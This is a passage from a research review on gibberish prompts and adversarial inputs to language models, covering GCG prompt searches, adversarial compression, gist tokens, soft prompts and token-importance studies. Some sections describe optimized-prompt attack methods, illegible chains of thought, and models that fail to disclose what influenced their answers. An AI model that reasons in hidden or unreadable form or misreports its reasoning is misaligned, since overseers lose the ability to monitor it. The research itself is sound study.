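$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature without this property is non-robust. Training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, so the classifier learns both robust and non-robust features, and an attacker can exploit the non-robust ones.

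To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs imperceptibly so that a classifier assigned each to a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabeled the photographs with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "ship". A new classifier trained only on these pictures identified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. When each wrong label instead depended systematically on the true class, so that the visible content misled the classifier during training, it still identified 43.7% correctly. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs. This would also explain why adversarial images transfer between classifiers, because separate classifiers learn the same patterns.

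In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied that other adversarial images contain no such patterns. He searched for changes that fooled one classifier but not ten similar ones. Images with these changes fooled a newly trained classifier in the intended way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images made by the standard method. A classifier trained on them failed on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They said that they had never claimed all adversarial images come from useful features, and that the result strengthened the link between features and transfer.

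Other replies questioned how much the relabeling experiment proves. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a working classifier on unaltered pictures that were all mislabeled, and argued that Ilyas and colleagues' result was a special case of learning from a model's errors. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), non-robust features are hardly usable when a network learns in other ways, such as without labels, so they are more like shortcuts for one kind of training.

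In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) treated features and bugs as two ends of a spectrum and placed each image on it by measuring its effect on separately trained copies of the classifier. Bugs were also fragile. After the slight crops, rotations and color changes used in training, about 86% of the images designed not to transfer returned to their correct label, while 95% of standard adversarial images kept the wrong one.

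Nakkiran's conclusion that the answer depends on how one finds the examples also applies to gibberish. Duan and colleagues required each string to work on two models, which tends to filter out strings that exploit the quirks of only one. Their strings also transfer, so they count as features by the standard of the image debate. But this method would rarely find a gibberish prompt that exploits a bug in a single model, so we can't learn from the study how common such prompts are.

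### A private code or damaged English

"Feature" has a weaker sense in Duan and colleagues' title than in the title it echoes. In the relabeling experiment, the visible content was useless or misleading, and only patterns that people could not see predicted the label. In the gibberish passages, people can read much of the useful content. An equivalent experiment would need a string with readable words about stock prices that models translate as a story about starfish.

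In the nearest thing to such an experiment, described in the paper's discussion of limitations, Duan and colleagues started the search without any of the original English words and barred it from adding them. They report that performance was "significantly sub-optimal" but give no figures. If models had a private vocabulary rich enough to express these passages, the search should have worked without the English words. The failure is not conclusive, because such a vocabulary might exist and the search might be too weak to find it from a bad starting point. Duan and colleagues expect better searches to produce stranger strings that work better. For now, the evidence that gibberish carries content comes from strings that still contain a good part of the original text.

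An NUS Computing article goes much further, concluding that the language models understand "isn't really ours at all". But it also describes models as finding keywords and putting them back together, as a person would with a badly garbled telegram. The article calls the strings completely unintelligible to humans, but Duan and colleagues report no test of that. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. People might also be able to answer many of the questions about EcoGardens and GoldMine. There seems to be no published rebuttal of Duan and colleagues, but their own account of the mechanism supports the view that the strings are degraded text rather than a private code.

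The results are much harder to reconcile with pure conditioning. If a string only made certain topics more likely, a model should fail on questions about details that can't be guessed from the topic, such as the name EcoGardens in a business news story or a total of 49 in a problem about starfish. Models that answer such questions must be using particular words and numbers from the string, and in the arithmetic problems they must often be recovering the relations between them. For these strings, this rules out any form of the conditioning reading strong enough to make predictions. That reading may still be right for gibberish from searches that start with random tokens and aim at a single short answer, since nothing in those searches requires the string to preserve the details of a passage.

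## How much a gibberish prompt can carry, compared with codes models are trained to read

A gibberish prompt looks like compressed text because the model seems to recover a whole request from a short jumble of tokens. Whether it is compressed depends on how much information a string of tokens can hold, and on how much of that capacity a search for such prompts uses.

### A budget of 300 bits

Each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 15 bits, so a twenty-token prompt can carry at most about 300. Specifying a twenty-token text from the same vocabulary also takes at most about 300 bits, so in principle there could be a twenty-token prompt for every twenty-token text, even a meaningless one.

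If a model always picks the most probable next token, each prompt leads to exactly one reply. There are as many twenty-token prompts as twenty-token texts, so every text can be reached only if no two prompts lead to the same one. In real models, a great many prompts lead to the same ordinary replies. Some texts must therefore be out of reach, and they are more likely to be meaningless strings than sentences.

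### Twenty tokens for a given sentence

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, measured how often a search can find a twenty-token prompt that makes a model write a particular sentence. They used GCG, starting from a row of exclamation marks and running 1,000 rounds of token swaps. The 800 targets were 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia, 200 news headlines, 200 opening sentences from corporate emails and 200 entries from a collection of harmful strings. A prompt succeeded if the reply contained the target word for word.

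| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The search succeeded far less often on longer targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B. For targets longer than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10% respectively. (These figures appear to pool all 800 targets.) Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of a reply, because each later token depends increasingly on what the model has already written. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on LLaMA2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia targets and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

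By a rough calculation, these searches used only a small part of the available bits. The perplexities in the paper are evidently logarithms, since some are below 1. For 60 statements about Harry Potter, LLaMA2-7B's average was 3.19, or about 4.6 bits per token. At that rate, a ten-token sentence takes 46 bits and a 25-token sentence takes 115. The searches were therefore reliable only when the target needed about a sixth of the 300 bits available, and they usually failed when it needed more than a third. Sentences full of obscure names take more bits per token, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

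When Cherepanova and Zou searched for prompts that would make a model output random strings of tokens, of various lengths, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. The prompt's limited capacity can't be the whole reason, since a random string of ten tokens takes 150 bits to specify, half of what the prompt could hold. A better search might find more of these prompts, so the share of random strings that have one could be higher than 3%. But the same search often found prompts for ordinary sentences, and the main difference is that the model was already more likely to produce those.

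The Harry Potter statements allow a more controlled comparison, because the same texts can be tested on two versions of one model that share a vocabulary. The search succeeded for 66% of the statements on LLaMA2-7B and for 36% on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The statements were less likely under the second version, with an average loss per token of 4.28 instead of 3.19, so each token was about a third as probable on average. The extra training may have changed other things too, but the result is what one would expect if a prompt works by picking out a text that is already likely under the model.

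### What the strings contain

On average, about two of the twenty tokens in a prompt also occurred in its target, and prompts that shared more tokens were not significantly more successful. This is weaker evidence against the degraded-text reading than it seems, because counting identical tokens misses most of the resemblance. The prompt for the headline "Regina police searching for 39-year-old woman missing for a week" contained "thirty nin", "woman", "week", "Regina", "Police" and "searching". A person can see that "thirty nin" stands for "39", though the two share no token. The prompt for "Porrorchis is a genus of worms belonging to the family Plagiorhynchidae" contained "family", "genus" and "Pororno".

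Other tokens indicate where the target came from. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki", "ipedia" or "Wikipedia", although none of these occurred in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes included "news" or "title". Such tokens condition the model's predictions through their ordinary associations, making a whole style of writing more likely, such as an encyclopedia entry that opens by saying what its subject is.

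One prompt that failed contained both kinds of token. The target sentence was "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza", and the prompt included "Mosk", "Russian", "Studio", "finishing" and "zweiten", a German word for "second". Vicuna-7B wrote the sentence correctly as far as "Russian", then attributed the album to a post-hardcore band called Glintshake. The fragments conveyed almost everything except which group made the album, and nobody could have guessed that from them.

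Successful prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of them, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Deleting the punctuation from prompts for the LLaMA2 models broke 97%, even though this leaves the readable words intact. So keywords alone don't determine the exact wording of the output, though they may convey its subject.

Changing one character in a densely packed code, such as a compressed file, can make the rest unreadable, so the fragility of gibberish prompts doesn't show that they have no content. The text a model writes after a token is changed would be more informative. If the prompt were a code, a new token should often produce another sensible text that differs from the target in a regular way. Cherepanova and Zou recorded only whether the model still produced the exact target.

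They also compared their strings with a readable prompt, "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. For Wikipedia sentences, LLaMA2-7B gave each token of the target an average probability of about 55% after the gibberish and 15% after the instruction. Vicuna-7B gave 77% after the gibberish and 91% after the instruction. LLaMA2's chat models may tend to open with a phrase such as "Sure!", which an optimized string can prevent but an instruction to repeat does not. If so, the gibberish did better on LLaMA2-7B because it suppressed that opening, not because it conveyed the sentence better.

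The prompts' perplexity was about as high as that of random tokens. They scored between random strings and natural prompts on a measure of order, but much closer to the random strings. The wiki cues and surviving fragments could account for that much order without a grammar.

### Prompts shorter than the text they retrieve

If a model has stored a text, a short prompt may be enough to retrieve it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this into a test of what a model has memorized. For a model $M$ and a text $y$, they look for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model write exactly $y$, and compare the lengths in tokens:

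$$\text{ratio}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

If the shortest prompt that produces a 24-token quotation has six tokens, the ratio of text length to prompt length is 4. A text counts as memorized under this definition if its ratio is above 1, meaning the prompt is shorter than the text.

Their search starts with five random tokens. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it doesn't, with five more. The search can miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one.

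In one example, adding two optimized tokens, "Iron imper", to the request "Give me a famous quote." made Llama-2-7B-chat reply with the whole quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". Two tokens were enough to produce sixteen words because the request had already narrowed the choice to famous quotations, and "imper" is the beginning of the right one. Such a hint works only if the model has already learned the rest of the quotation.

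Tests on other kinds of text support this explanation. With Pythia-1.4B, the search gave these results:

| Text | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 47% |
| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 11% |
| News published after the model's training | None |
| Random tokens | None |

Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data fell between the famous quotations and the news. The memorized ones tended to follow formulas that recur across the internet, such as saying that a certain building is a historic apartment building in Indianapolis.

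The paraphrases express the same ideas as the quotations, but their average ratio was 0.68, compared with 1.17 for the originals. If the prompts encoded ideas in a compact internal language, rewording the output should have mattered less. The short prompts instead depended on the model having memorized the exact words. Even for famous quotations, an average of 1.17 means that the prompts were only slightly shorter than the text, and more than half the quotations could not be compressed.

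The news sentences show that a model's familiarity with English is not enough to make a text compressible in this sense. English is quite predictable, and a good program could use Pythia's predictions to encode those sentences in far fewer bits. But a prompt can't correct the model at each step, so it must make every word of the sentence the most probable choice in advance.

A twenty-token gibberish prompt therefore usually selects from texts to which the model already assigns high probability, rather than compressing its target. The less the model has learned about a text, the more of that text the prompt has to include. Two tokens can retrieve a famous quotation, but the prompt for the sentence about *Porrorchis* had to include a garbled version of the name.

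### Instructions packed into a gist token

Codes that researchers have built deliberately also give an idea of what real compression looks like. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, trained a model to compress an instruction into a single added token. A Transformer computes vectors for each token in a text, using the vectors of earlier tokens. Mu and colleagues placed a "gist token" after each instruction and blocked all tokens after it from using the instruction's vectors, so the model had to learn to store the information it needed to carry out the instruction in the gist token's vectors.

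They trained LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) on about 130,000 examples. ChatGPT then judged each model's replies against those of a version that could see the full instruction. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B.

| What the model received | Instructions from training | New instructions of the same kind | New instructions written by people |
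|---|---|---|---|
| One gist token | 48.6% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| One keyword from the instruction | 34.5% | 29.3% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 31.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |

The instructions written by people averaged 26 tokens, so replacing them with one gist token is 26-fold compression. Human judges compared replies to 100 of these instructions and preferred the gist version 52.3% of the time for LLaMA-7B, but only 40.6% of the time for FLAN-T5. The gist models mainly lost exact details. For example, when asked to choose from a list of news categories, one replied "Culture" instead of "Arts & Culture".

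For the keyword row, Mu and colleagues replaced each instruction with the first token of its most distinctive word and trained the model on the result. The model did only slightly better than with no instruction, which shows how little one ordinary token can do, even with training. A gist token's symbol is the same every time, so it carries no information. The information is in the token's vectors, which take up about a megabyte in LLaMA-7B, or roughly eight million bits, compared with 15 for the choice of a token. The model surely uses only a small part of that space, but the vectors can hold detail that no single word could.

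A model trained to use gist tokens can also compress an instruction that wasn't in its training data as soon as it reads it, with no further search, because it has learned a general method for writing and reading these messages. No one has shown this for gibberish prompts. Each gibberish prompt comes from a separate search for its target, and nothing from that search carries over to the next one.

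### Vectors that store long texts

Large amounts of text can also be packed into a small input without training the model. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimized only a single input vector for each text (a soft prompt of length one), so that the model would write out the text when given that vector.

Kuratov and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, with at least 99% of tokens correct. The limit was the same for old books, which the model had probably seen in training, and for fan fiction published after its release, but it was only 792 tokens for random words. The difference almost disappeared when they measured capacity in bits, as the reduction in the model's uncertainty about the text. The average was about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words. Ordinary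 prose takes up less of the vector per token because the model can predict part of it unaided.

The success with random words contrasts sharply with the failures in *Talking Nonsense*. A frozen model will write meaningless text if the input is precise enough, so the obstacle must lie partly in the tokens. A soft prompt is not limited to the fixed vectors of real tokens. Each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary can carry at most 17 bits, so a prompt would need at least 280 tokens to supply the 4,870 bits that one soft-prompt vector supplied.

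But a model that can reproduce a text from a vector may not have understood the vector. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) showed that 99% accuracy can be misleading, because the test gives the model the correct text so far and has it predict only the next token. Most of the remaining errors fell on the first two tokens, so when the model had to write the text by itself, it often went wrong immediately and never recovered. With 1,568 tokens in the vector, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.96% on the assisted test and 40% when writing alone. Tarasov and colleagues fixed this by adding the text to the vector one token at a time, continuing only while the reproduction was perfect, and still stored 1,438 tokens on average.

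They then tested whether a model can use the text stored in a vector. They stored the text of each multiple-choice question in a vector and put the vector in front of that question. A model that understood the vector would have read the same question twice, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41% at choosing sensible continuations of everyday descriptions, and from 64% to 43% on school science questions, where guessing gives 25%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same position did little harm.

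The multiple-choice tests left the readable text in place, so they show that the vector interferes with reading, not that it contains nothing usable. But other results make it hard to see the vectors as messages in a common code. Vectors optimized separately for the same text ended up far apart and almost at right angles to each other. Tarasov and colleagues also used the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B to look for a limited set of directions that could serve many texts. The set they found for 50 book passages stored 742 tokens per passage, but it stored fewer than nine per passage on 50 new ones. They call the vectors' effect "brittle steering".

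Cherepanova and Zou used gibberish prompts to make a model write particular sentences. This is the same kind of success as making a model reproduce a stored text, which a vector can do perfectly while disrupting the model's ability to read. Duan and colleagues' question-answering test is better evidence that a gibberish prompt carries content, because it requires the model to use what is in the string.

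### Invented words and machine-only synonyms

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught invented words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, an assistant model. They added a new token to its vocabulary and trained only that token's vector. Each of the 2,100 training examples had a question, a request such as "Give me a ~word answer" (with the new token in place of "~word"), and a reply with the desired property, such as flattery, brevity or being wrong.

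On 100 new questions, the invented word for single-sentence answers moved Gemma 98% of the way from its usual behavior to the behavior in the training examples. The average over seven properties was 92%.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the invented words meant. Its answers were often apt, though it had never seen a definition. It defined the word for wrong answers as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt." To test whether these descriptions were accurate or only sounded plausible, the researchers replaced each invented word with its description and measured the effect. The table gives the share of the gap that each substitute closed.

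| Wanted property | Invented word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so they were not purely Gemma's work. Gemini may sometimes have based them on how Gemma behaved in those answers rather than on what Gemma said about the word.

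In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the invented token for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this **machine-only synonyms** because they seem unrelated to people but have the same effect on a model. The term refers to existing English words, not to the invented tokens.

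This may be weaker support for the message reading than it looks, because the sense of "lack" that the two models apparently share may not be private to models. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well leave things out too. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave little more than a few ingredients and "Repeat", which is a reasonable guess at what an answer with something lacking would look like. Hewitt and colleagues report no test in which people tried to interpret the words.

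Any unusual word might also shorten the replies, since "Give me a ... answer" already hints at something brief. The results for other proposed synonyms suggest that the choice of word matters. "Statement" closed 86% of the gap for single-sentence answers, while "record" closed none of it. But a proper control would put many unrelated words into the same request. Without it, "lack" is a striking case that the researchers noticed because it worked, much like the bird string from DALL-E 2.

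The invented words themselves come closer to supporting the view that gibberish prompts are messages. Hewitt and colleagues trained three together, for short answers, answers with numbers, and answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability, then tested them singly and in combination. When a request contained all three, 39% of the replies were short, 47% contained the required numbers and 67% were more probable. With examples in the prompt instead of invented words, the figures were 40%, 87% and 24%. The words combined imperfectly, since the one for numbers had worked 97% of the time by itself. Some of the training examples had also already contained combinations. Still, each word kept a recognizable part of its effect alongside the others, as a piece like "bundcules" would have to do if it were part of a message.

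The vocabulary had no such words before training gave these tokens their content. So the experiment shows that a model can use a word no person could read, but it does not make it more likely that searches have already been finding such words. Gemma could also describe most of the new words in English, which suggests that their vectors relied on concepts it had learned from ordinary text.

### Odd text that models write themselves

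Models can also produce gibberish. DALL-E 2's garbled captions raised the question of whether a model can interpret the gibberish it produces, and the same question has come up about reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct final answers, which does little to keep the chain of thought readable to people.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compares 14 models. Three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning and then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was noticeably more legible. A good answer after jumbled text can make it seem that the model used the jumble to reason in a language of its own.

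Part of the effect may have come from how R1 was hosted. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the same code on the same science questions and changed only the company that hosted the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original experiment, 29.4% of the examples scored above 7, while in the rerun none scored above 5. Both hosts apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a large part of R1's illegibility depended on how the model was run, so that part can't be a stable feature of how R1 thinks.

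A stranger example is "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", written by OpenAI's o3 and quoted by a commenter in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on chains of thought. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since such a code would be unlikely to repeat a word immediately. On this account, o3's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. But repetition is weak evidence, because ordinary languages repeat words too, and useful codes often include redundancy.

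Whether a model uses such text is a separate question from whether people can read it. Models do use readable reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted short hints into the reasoning of three models and collected 45,000 samples. The hints reliably changed the answers. When the researchers asked about the change, the models usually gave unrelated explanations, and for the most extreme hints they did not disclose the hints' influence more than 90% of the time. A model's explanation of its odd words would therefore be poor evidence of what those words do.

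Another sign that models can use written reasoning comes from a method for combining several attempts at a problem. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt a problem several times and passed only the last 4,000 tokens of each attempt to the next round. The method improved the model's results, and it scored 91.9% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. In later rounds the model must have used something in those passages, perhaps the reasoning or perhaps just the answers that the earlier attempts had reached.

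The best evidence on damaged reasoning comes from small models trained for the purpose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used models about the size of GPT-2 and artificial school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step. Some models learned from worked solutions in which 10% of the tokens in certain sentences had been shuffled. None of the solutions they wrote passed the check, yet their answers were almost as accurate as those of models trained on clean solutions. Evidently, written steps can help a model even when they don't form a valid argument. But most of each solution was intact, so the models could have relied on the undamaged part, as the degraded-text reading would suggest.

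Illegible text might also help a model without carrying any content, because each token the model writes gives it another round of computation before it answers. Deleting the odd words would remove both that computation and any content, so a drop in accuracy would not show which one had helped. Replacing them with the same number of neutral tokens would be a fairer comparison, although the substitutes may also disrupt a model that has learned to write in an odd style.

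*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests more directly for a private code in models whose writing has changed under training that rewards correct answers. It hides a mathematics problem, cuts off the reasoning before the answer, and asks a model to predict the numerical answer from what remains. The model doing the predicting is either the one that wrote the reasoning or a different one. If a model could predict the answer from its own reasoning when other capable models could not, that would be evidence of a private code. If other models did equally well, the text would be odd but not private. If no model could do it, the odd words would probably not contain the answer in any form that a model can read back.

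## Which tokens matter, and what happens inside the network

Researchers can study how a gibberish prompt works by changing its tokens and seeing how the output changes, or by recording what happens inside the network as it processes the prompt. The most detailed study of the tokens is *Evil twins are not that evil*, in which Rakotonirina and colleagues analyzed 208 ten-token prompts for the base model Pythia-6.9B.

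They took Wikipedia passages that broke off mid-sentence and recorded how Pythia continued each one when it always picked the most probable next token. To exclude memorized text, they dropped passages that the model continued much as the real article did. They then used a version of GCG to search for ten tokens that would make Pythia produce exactly the same continuation. The continuations averaged about eight tokens. One passage ended with the name of a film critic, the word "wrote" and an opening quotation mark, and Pythia continued, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The gibberish prompt for this continuation contains the word "critics" and also ends with a quotation mark.

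### Removing tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so about 19% of all tokens were unnecessary. Digits, punctuation, scraps of code and other non-words made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the remaining ones. The search always fills ten slots, even when fewer tokens would produce the same continuation, so some of what makes a gibberish prompt look strange is leftover material. In the film example, the unnecessary tokens included "proper", "SP" and "184".

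The share of prompts that could be shortened varied between models, from 86% for Pythia-12B to 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only assistant tested. These figures come from only 129 and 104 prompts, respectively.

The last token was almost never removable, and replacing it nearly always ruined the continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in Pythia's training text. Most pairs inside the gibberish prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as a pair in ordinary text. The search apparently gets the right first word by picking a token that such words normally follow, so this part of the prompt works by ordinary conditioning and needs no hidden content.

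### Keywords and fillers

The researchers then replaced each token in the shortened prompts with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training text. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The number of substitutes varied widely, with a mean of 303 and a median of 15.

Rakotonirina and colleagues call tokens with few substitutes **keywords** and tokens with many substitutes **fillers**. A keyword's substitutes tended to be related to it. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". The relation was often loose, as when "then" replaced "before" or "leaving" replaced "forming". The substitutes for fillers were a mixture of word fragments, numbers and common surnames such as "Smith" and "Moore". Deleting a filler changes the continuation, but many unrelated tokens can replace it without doing so.

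After pruning, one of their prompts reads "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides". Pythia continues it with "to sell it to pay off her debts." The table gives a plausible interpretation of each word's role.

| Word | Apparent link to the continuation |
|---|---|
| decides | Leads naturally into "to sell" |
| Anne | Explains "her" |
| creditors | Explains "pay off" and "debts" |
| painting | Is something that one can sell |
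| stylish, 1876, escaped | No obvious link |

Two of the reported replacements support this interpretation. When "Im" replaced "Anne", the continuation became "to sell it to a wealthy collector", which kept the sale but dropped "her debts". When a pair of brackets replaced "creditors", Anne decided "to take a break from her work and go for a walk". A person who saw only the original seven words could probably guess that Anne was going to sell a painting because she owed money.

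The four researchers also judged by eye whether individual tokens were important. The tokens they considered important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 35 for the others. (The paper's main text gives 15 instead of 35, but 15 is the median for all tokens.) All four agreed on 63% of a sample of about 50 tokens, whereas four coin tosses would all match 12.5% of the time. But they could see the continuation when they made these judgments, so although the result shows that people can recognize the important tokens afterwards, it doesn't show that they can predict what a gibberish prompt will do.

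A word with a similar ordinary meaning can often replace a keyword, as the degraded-text reading predicts. Fillers are harder to interpret because their substitutes are unrelated in ordinary meaning. The same fragments, numbers and surnames could replace fillers in many prompts with quite different continuations, and the 240 most frequent substitutes each appeared in about a tenth of the large sets of substitutes. These tokens probably contribute something much less specific than synonyms in a private vocabulary would, since a synonym should fit only where its particular meaning is needed.

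But "filler" understates how much these tokens matter. Non-words had the most substitutes, yet on average only 512 of the 10,000 candidates, or about 5%, could replace one. The simplest degraded-text account, in which almost anything can stand in for the unreadable parts, does not explain why the other 95% failed.

### Why the placeholder test gave a different answer

In their earlier study, Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with a single placeholder and found that very few replacements had no effect. This is compatible with the existence of fillers. If an average token accepts 303 of 10,000 substitutes, a random replacement will preserve the continuation only about 3% of the time, so a test with one fixed placeholder will make nearly every token look essential.

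The two studies also defined an effect differently. Melamed and colleagues measured changes in the probabilities of many possible replies, and almost any edit changes those a little. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether the single most probable continuation stayed the same. Suppose a replacement lowers the probability of the right next word from 0.6 to 0.5, and no other word exceeds 0.3. The most probable continuation stays the same, but the KL divergence is above zero.

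### Signs of composition

Some replacements changed only one word of the continuation, and in a sensible way. One prompt containing "Phoenix" led Pythia to write "the largest city in Arizona". Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed this to "the largest city in Canada". In another prompt, replacing "feather" with "bands" turned "a single bird" into "a single band".

To find out whether this was typical, Rakotonirina and colleagues collected all the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. They compared words using FastText, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. For each replacement, they checked whether the old token was closer to the new word than to the original word, and then did the same for the replacement token.

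If prompts always worked compositionally, the old token ("Phoenix") would always be closer to the old word ("Arizona"), and the replacement ("Toronto") would always be closer to the new one ("Canada"). If tokens had no connection with particular words in the output, both tokens would be closer to the new word equally often. The old token was closer to the new word in 48% of cases, and the replacement was closer in 59%. This difference of 11 percentage points indicates that parts of a prompt sometimes contribute separately to the output, but the tendency is weak and comes from a small, favorable selection of cases.

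The substitutes were all common tokens, so the experiment mainly shows that ordinary words can keep their ordinary meanings inside gibberish. It doesn't show that an unreadable piece like "bundcules" has a stable meaning, because nobody moved such a piece to another prompt and checked whether it had the same effect there.

### Word order

The order of the tokens before the last one in a gibberish prompt evidently matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues had expected the last token to depend on its position and the others to be a loose collection of keywords. They tested this by shuffling the tokens and comparing the new continuation with the old one using BLEU, a score based on shared words and phrases. Identical texts score 1, and the researchers considered texts scoring 0.2 or more only moderately different. Shuffling all the tokens gave an average score of 0.03, and keeping the last token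 in place raised it only to 0.06.

They suggest that the prompts contain short sequences that belong together, such as the pieces of a single word. Some neighboring pairs in the prompts also occur in the training text, in one order or the other. The prompt had the more common order in 60.5% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is some evidence that the prompts take local order from real language, but the effect is too small to explain the nearly total failure after shuffling.

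A private grammar could also explain the result. Like Melamed and colleagues' shuffling test, this test doesn't show whether a new order produced a different but coherent request.

### The same tests on ordinary text

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the tests on the Wikipedia passages themselves. They could shorten more than 99% of the passages without changing the model's continuation, deleting an average of 24 out of 39 tokens (61%). Many deletions came near the end of the passage. In one passage, they removed "the Government for" from "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury."

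Ordinary text is therefore much more redundant than gibberish. The deletions left about 15 tokens of a typical passage, often a list of words without the grammar connecting them. Such a list looks somewhat like a gibberish prompt and works for the same model, although everything in it came from an English sentence.

The last token was even more important in the Wikipedia passages than in the gibberish. The passages also contained keywords that a few related tokens could replace and fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. When the researchers shuffled the shortened passages, the average BLEU score fell to 0.02, slightly lower than for gibberish. These properties also appear when a model continues English, so none of them is evidence of a special language for gibberish.

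These results come from models with up to 12 billion parameters and from one kind of search. The task was also limited to continuing a single sentence, and a model that has to follow an instruction may need to use more of the prompt.

### Gibberish made of whole words

Prompt searches can return gibberish even when the vocabulary contains no word fragments, which would otherwise be an obvious explanation. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed and colleagues trained a small model on simple children's stories, using only whole words and punctuation marks as tokens. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." the search found "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom", followed by eight more words and a full stop.

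They deleted each token in turn and measured how much this changed the model's behavior. For a prompt $p$, the influence of token $i$ is

$$s_i = D(p \,\|\, p_{-i}),$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without that token and $D$ is the estimated KL divergence. The table shows the three most influential tokens in two pairs of prompts.

| Prompt | Most influential | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original about Tom | Full stop (14.8) | Tom (7.7) | played (2.1) |
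| Its gibberish substitute | Full stop (16.2) | Bee (2.8) | dancers (0.7) |
| Original about Bob showing a picture | Full stop (17.8) | Bob (1.1) | picture (0.9) |
| Its gibberish substitute | Exclamation mark (14.0) | Timothy (2.6) | Pete (0.7) |

In all four prompts, the final punctuation mark matters far more than anything else. Without it, the model has to finish the current sentence instead of starting a new one, which makes the sampled continuations very improbable. The measure depends heavily on the grammatical state in which a prompt leaves the model, and much less on the prompt's subject, so the full stop's importance doesn't mean that it contains most of the information about Tom.

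The same pattern appeared in many of the 17 open models that Melamed and colleagues also tested. One token usually had far more influence than the rest, in both gibberish and natural prompts. In base models, this token was most often a punctuation mark, and the other influential tokens were most often nouns. In assistants, the most influential token was also most often a noun. One possible reason is that an assistant's input normally has formatting tokens between the request and the reply, so the last token of the request is not the last token in the input.

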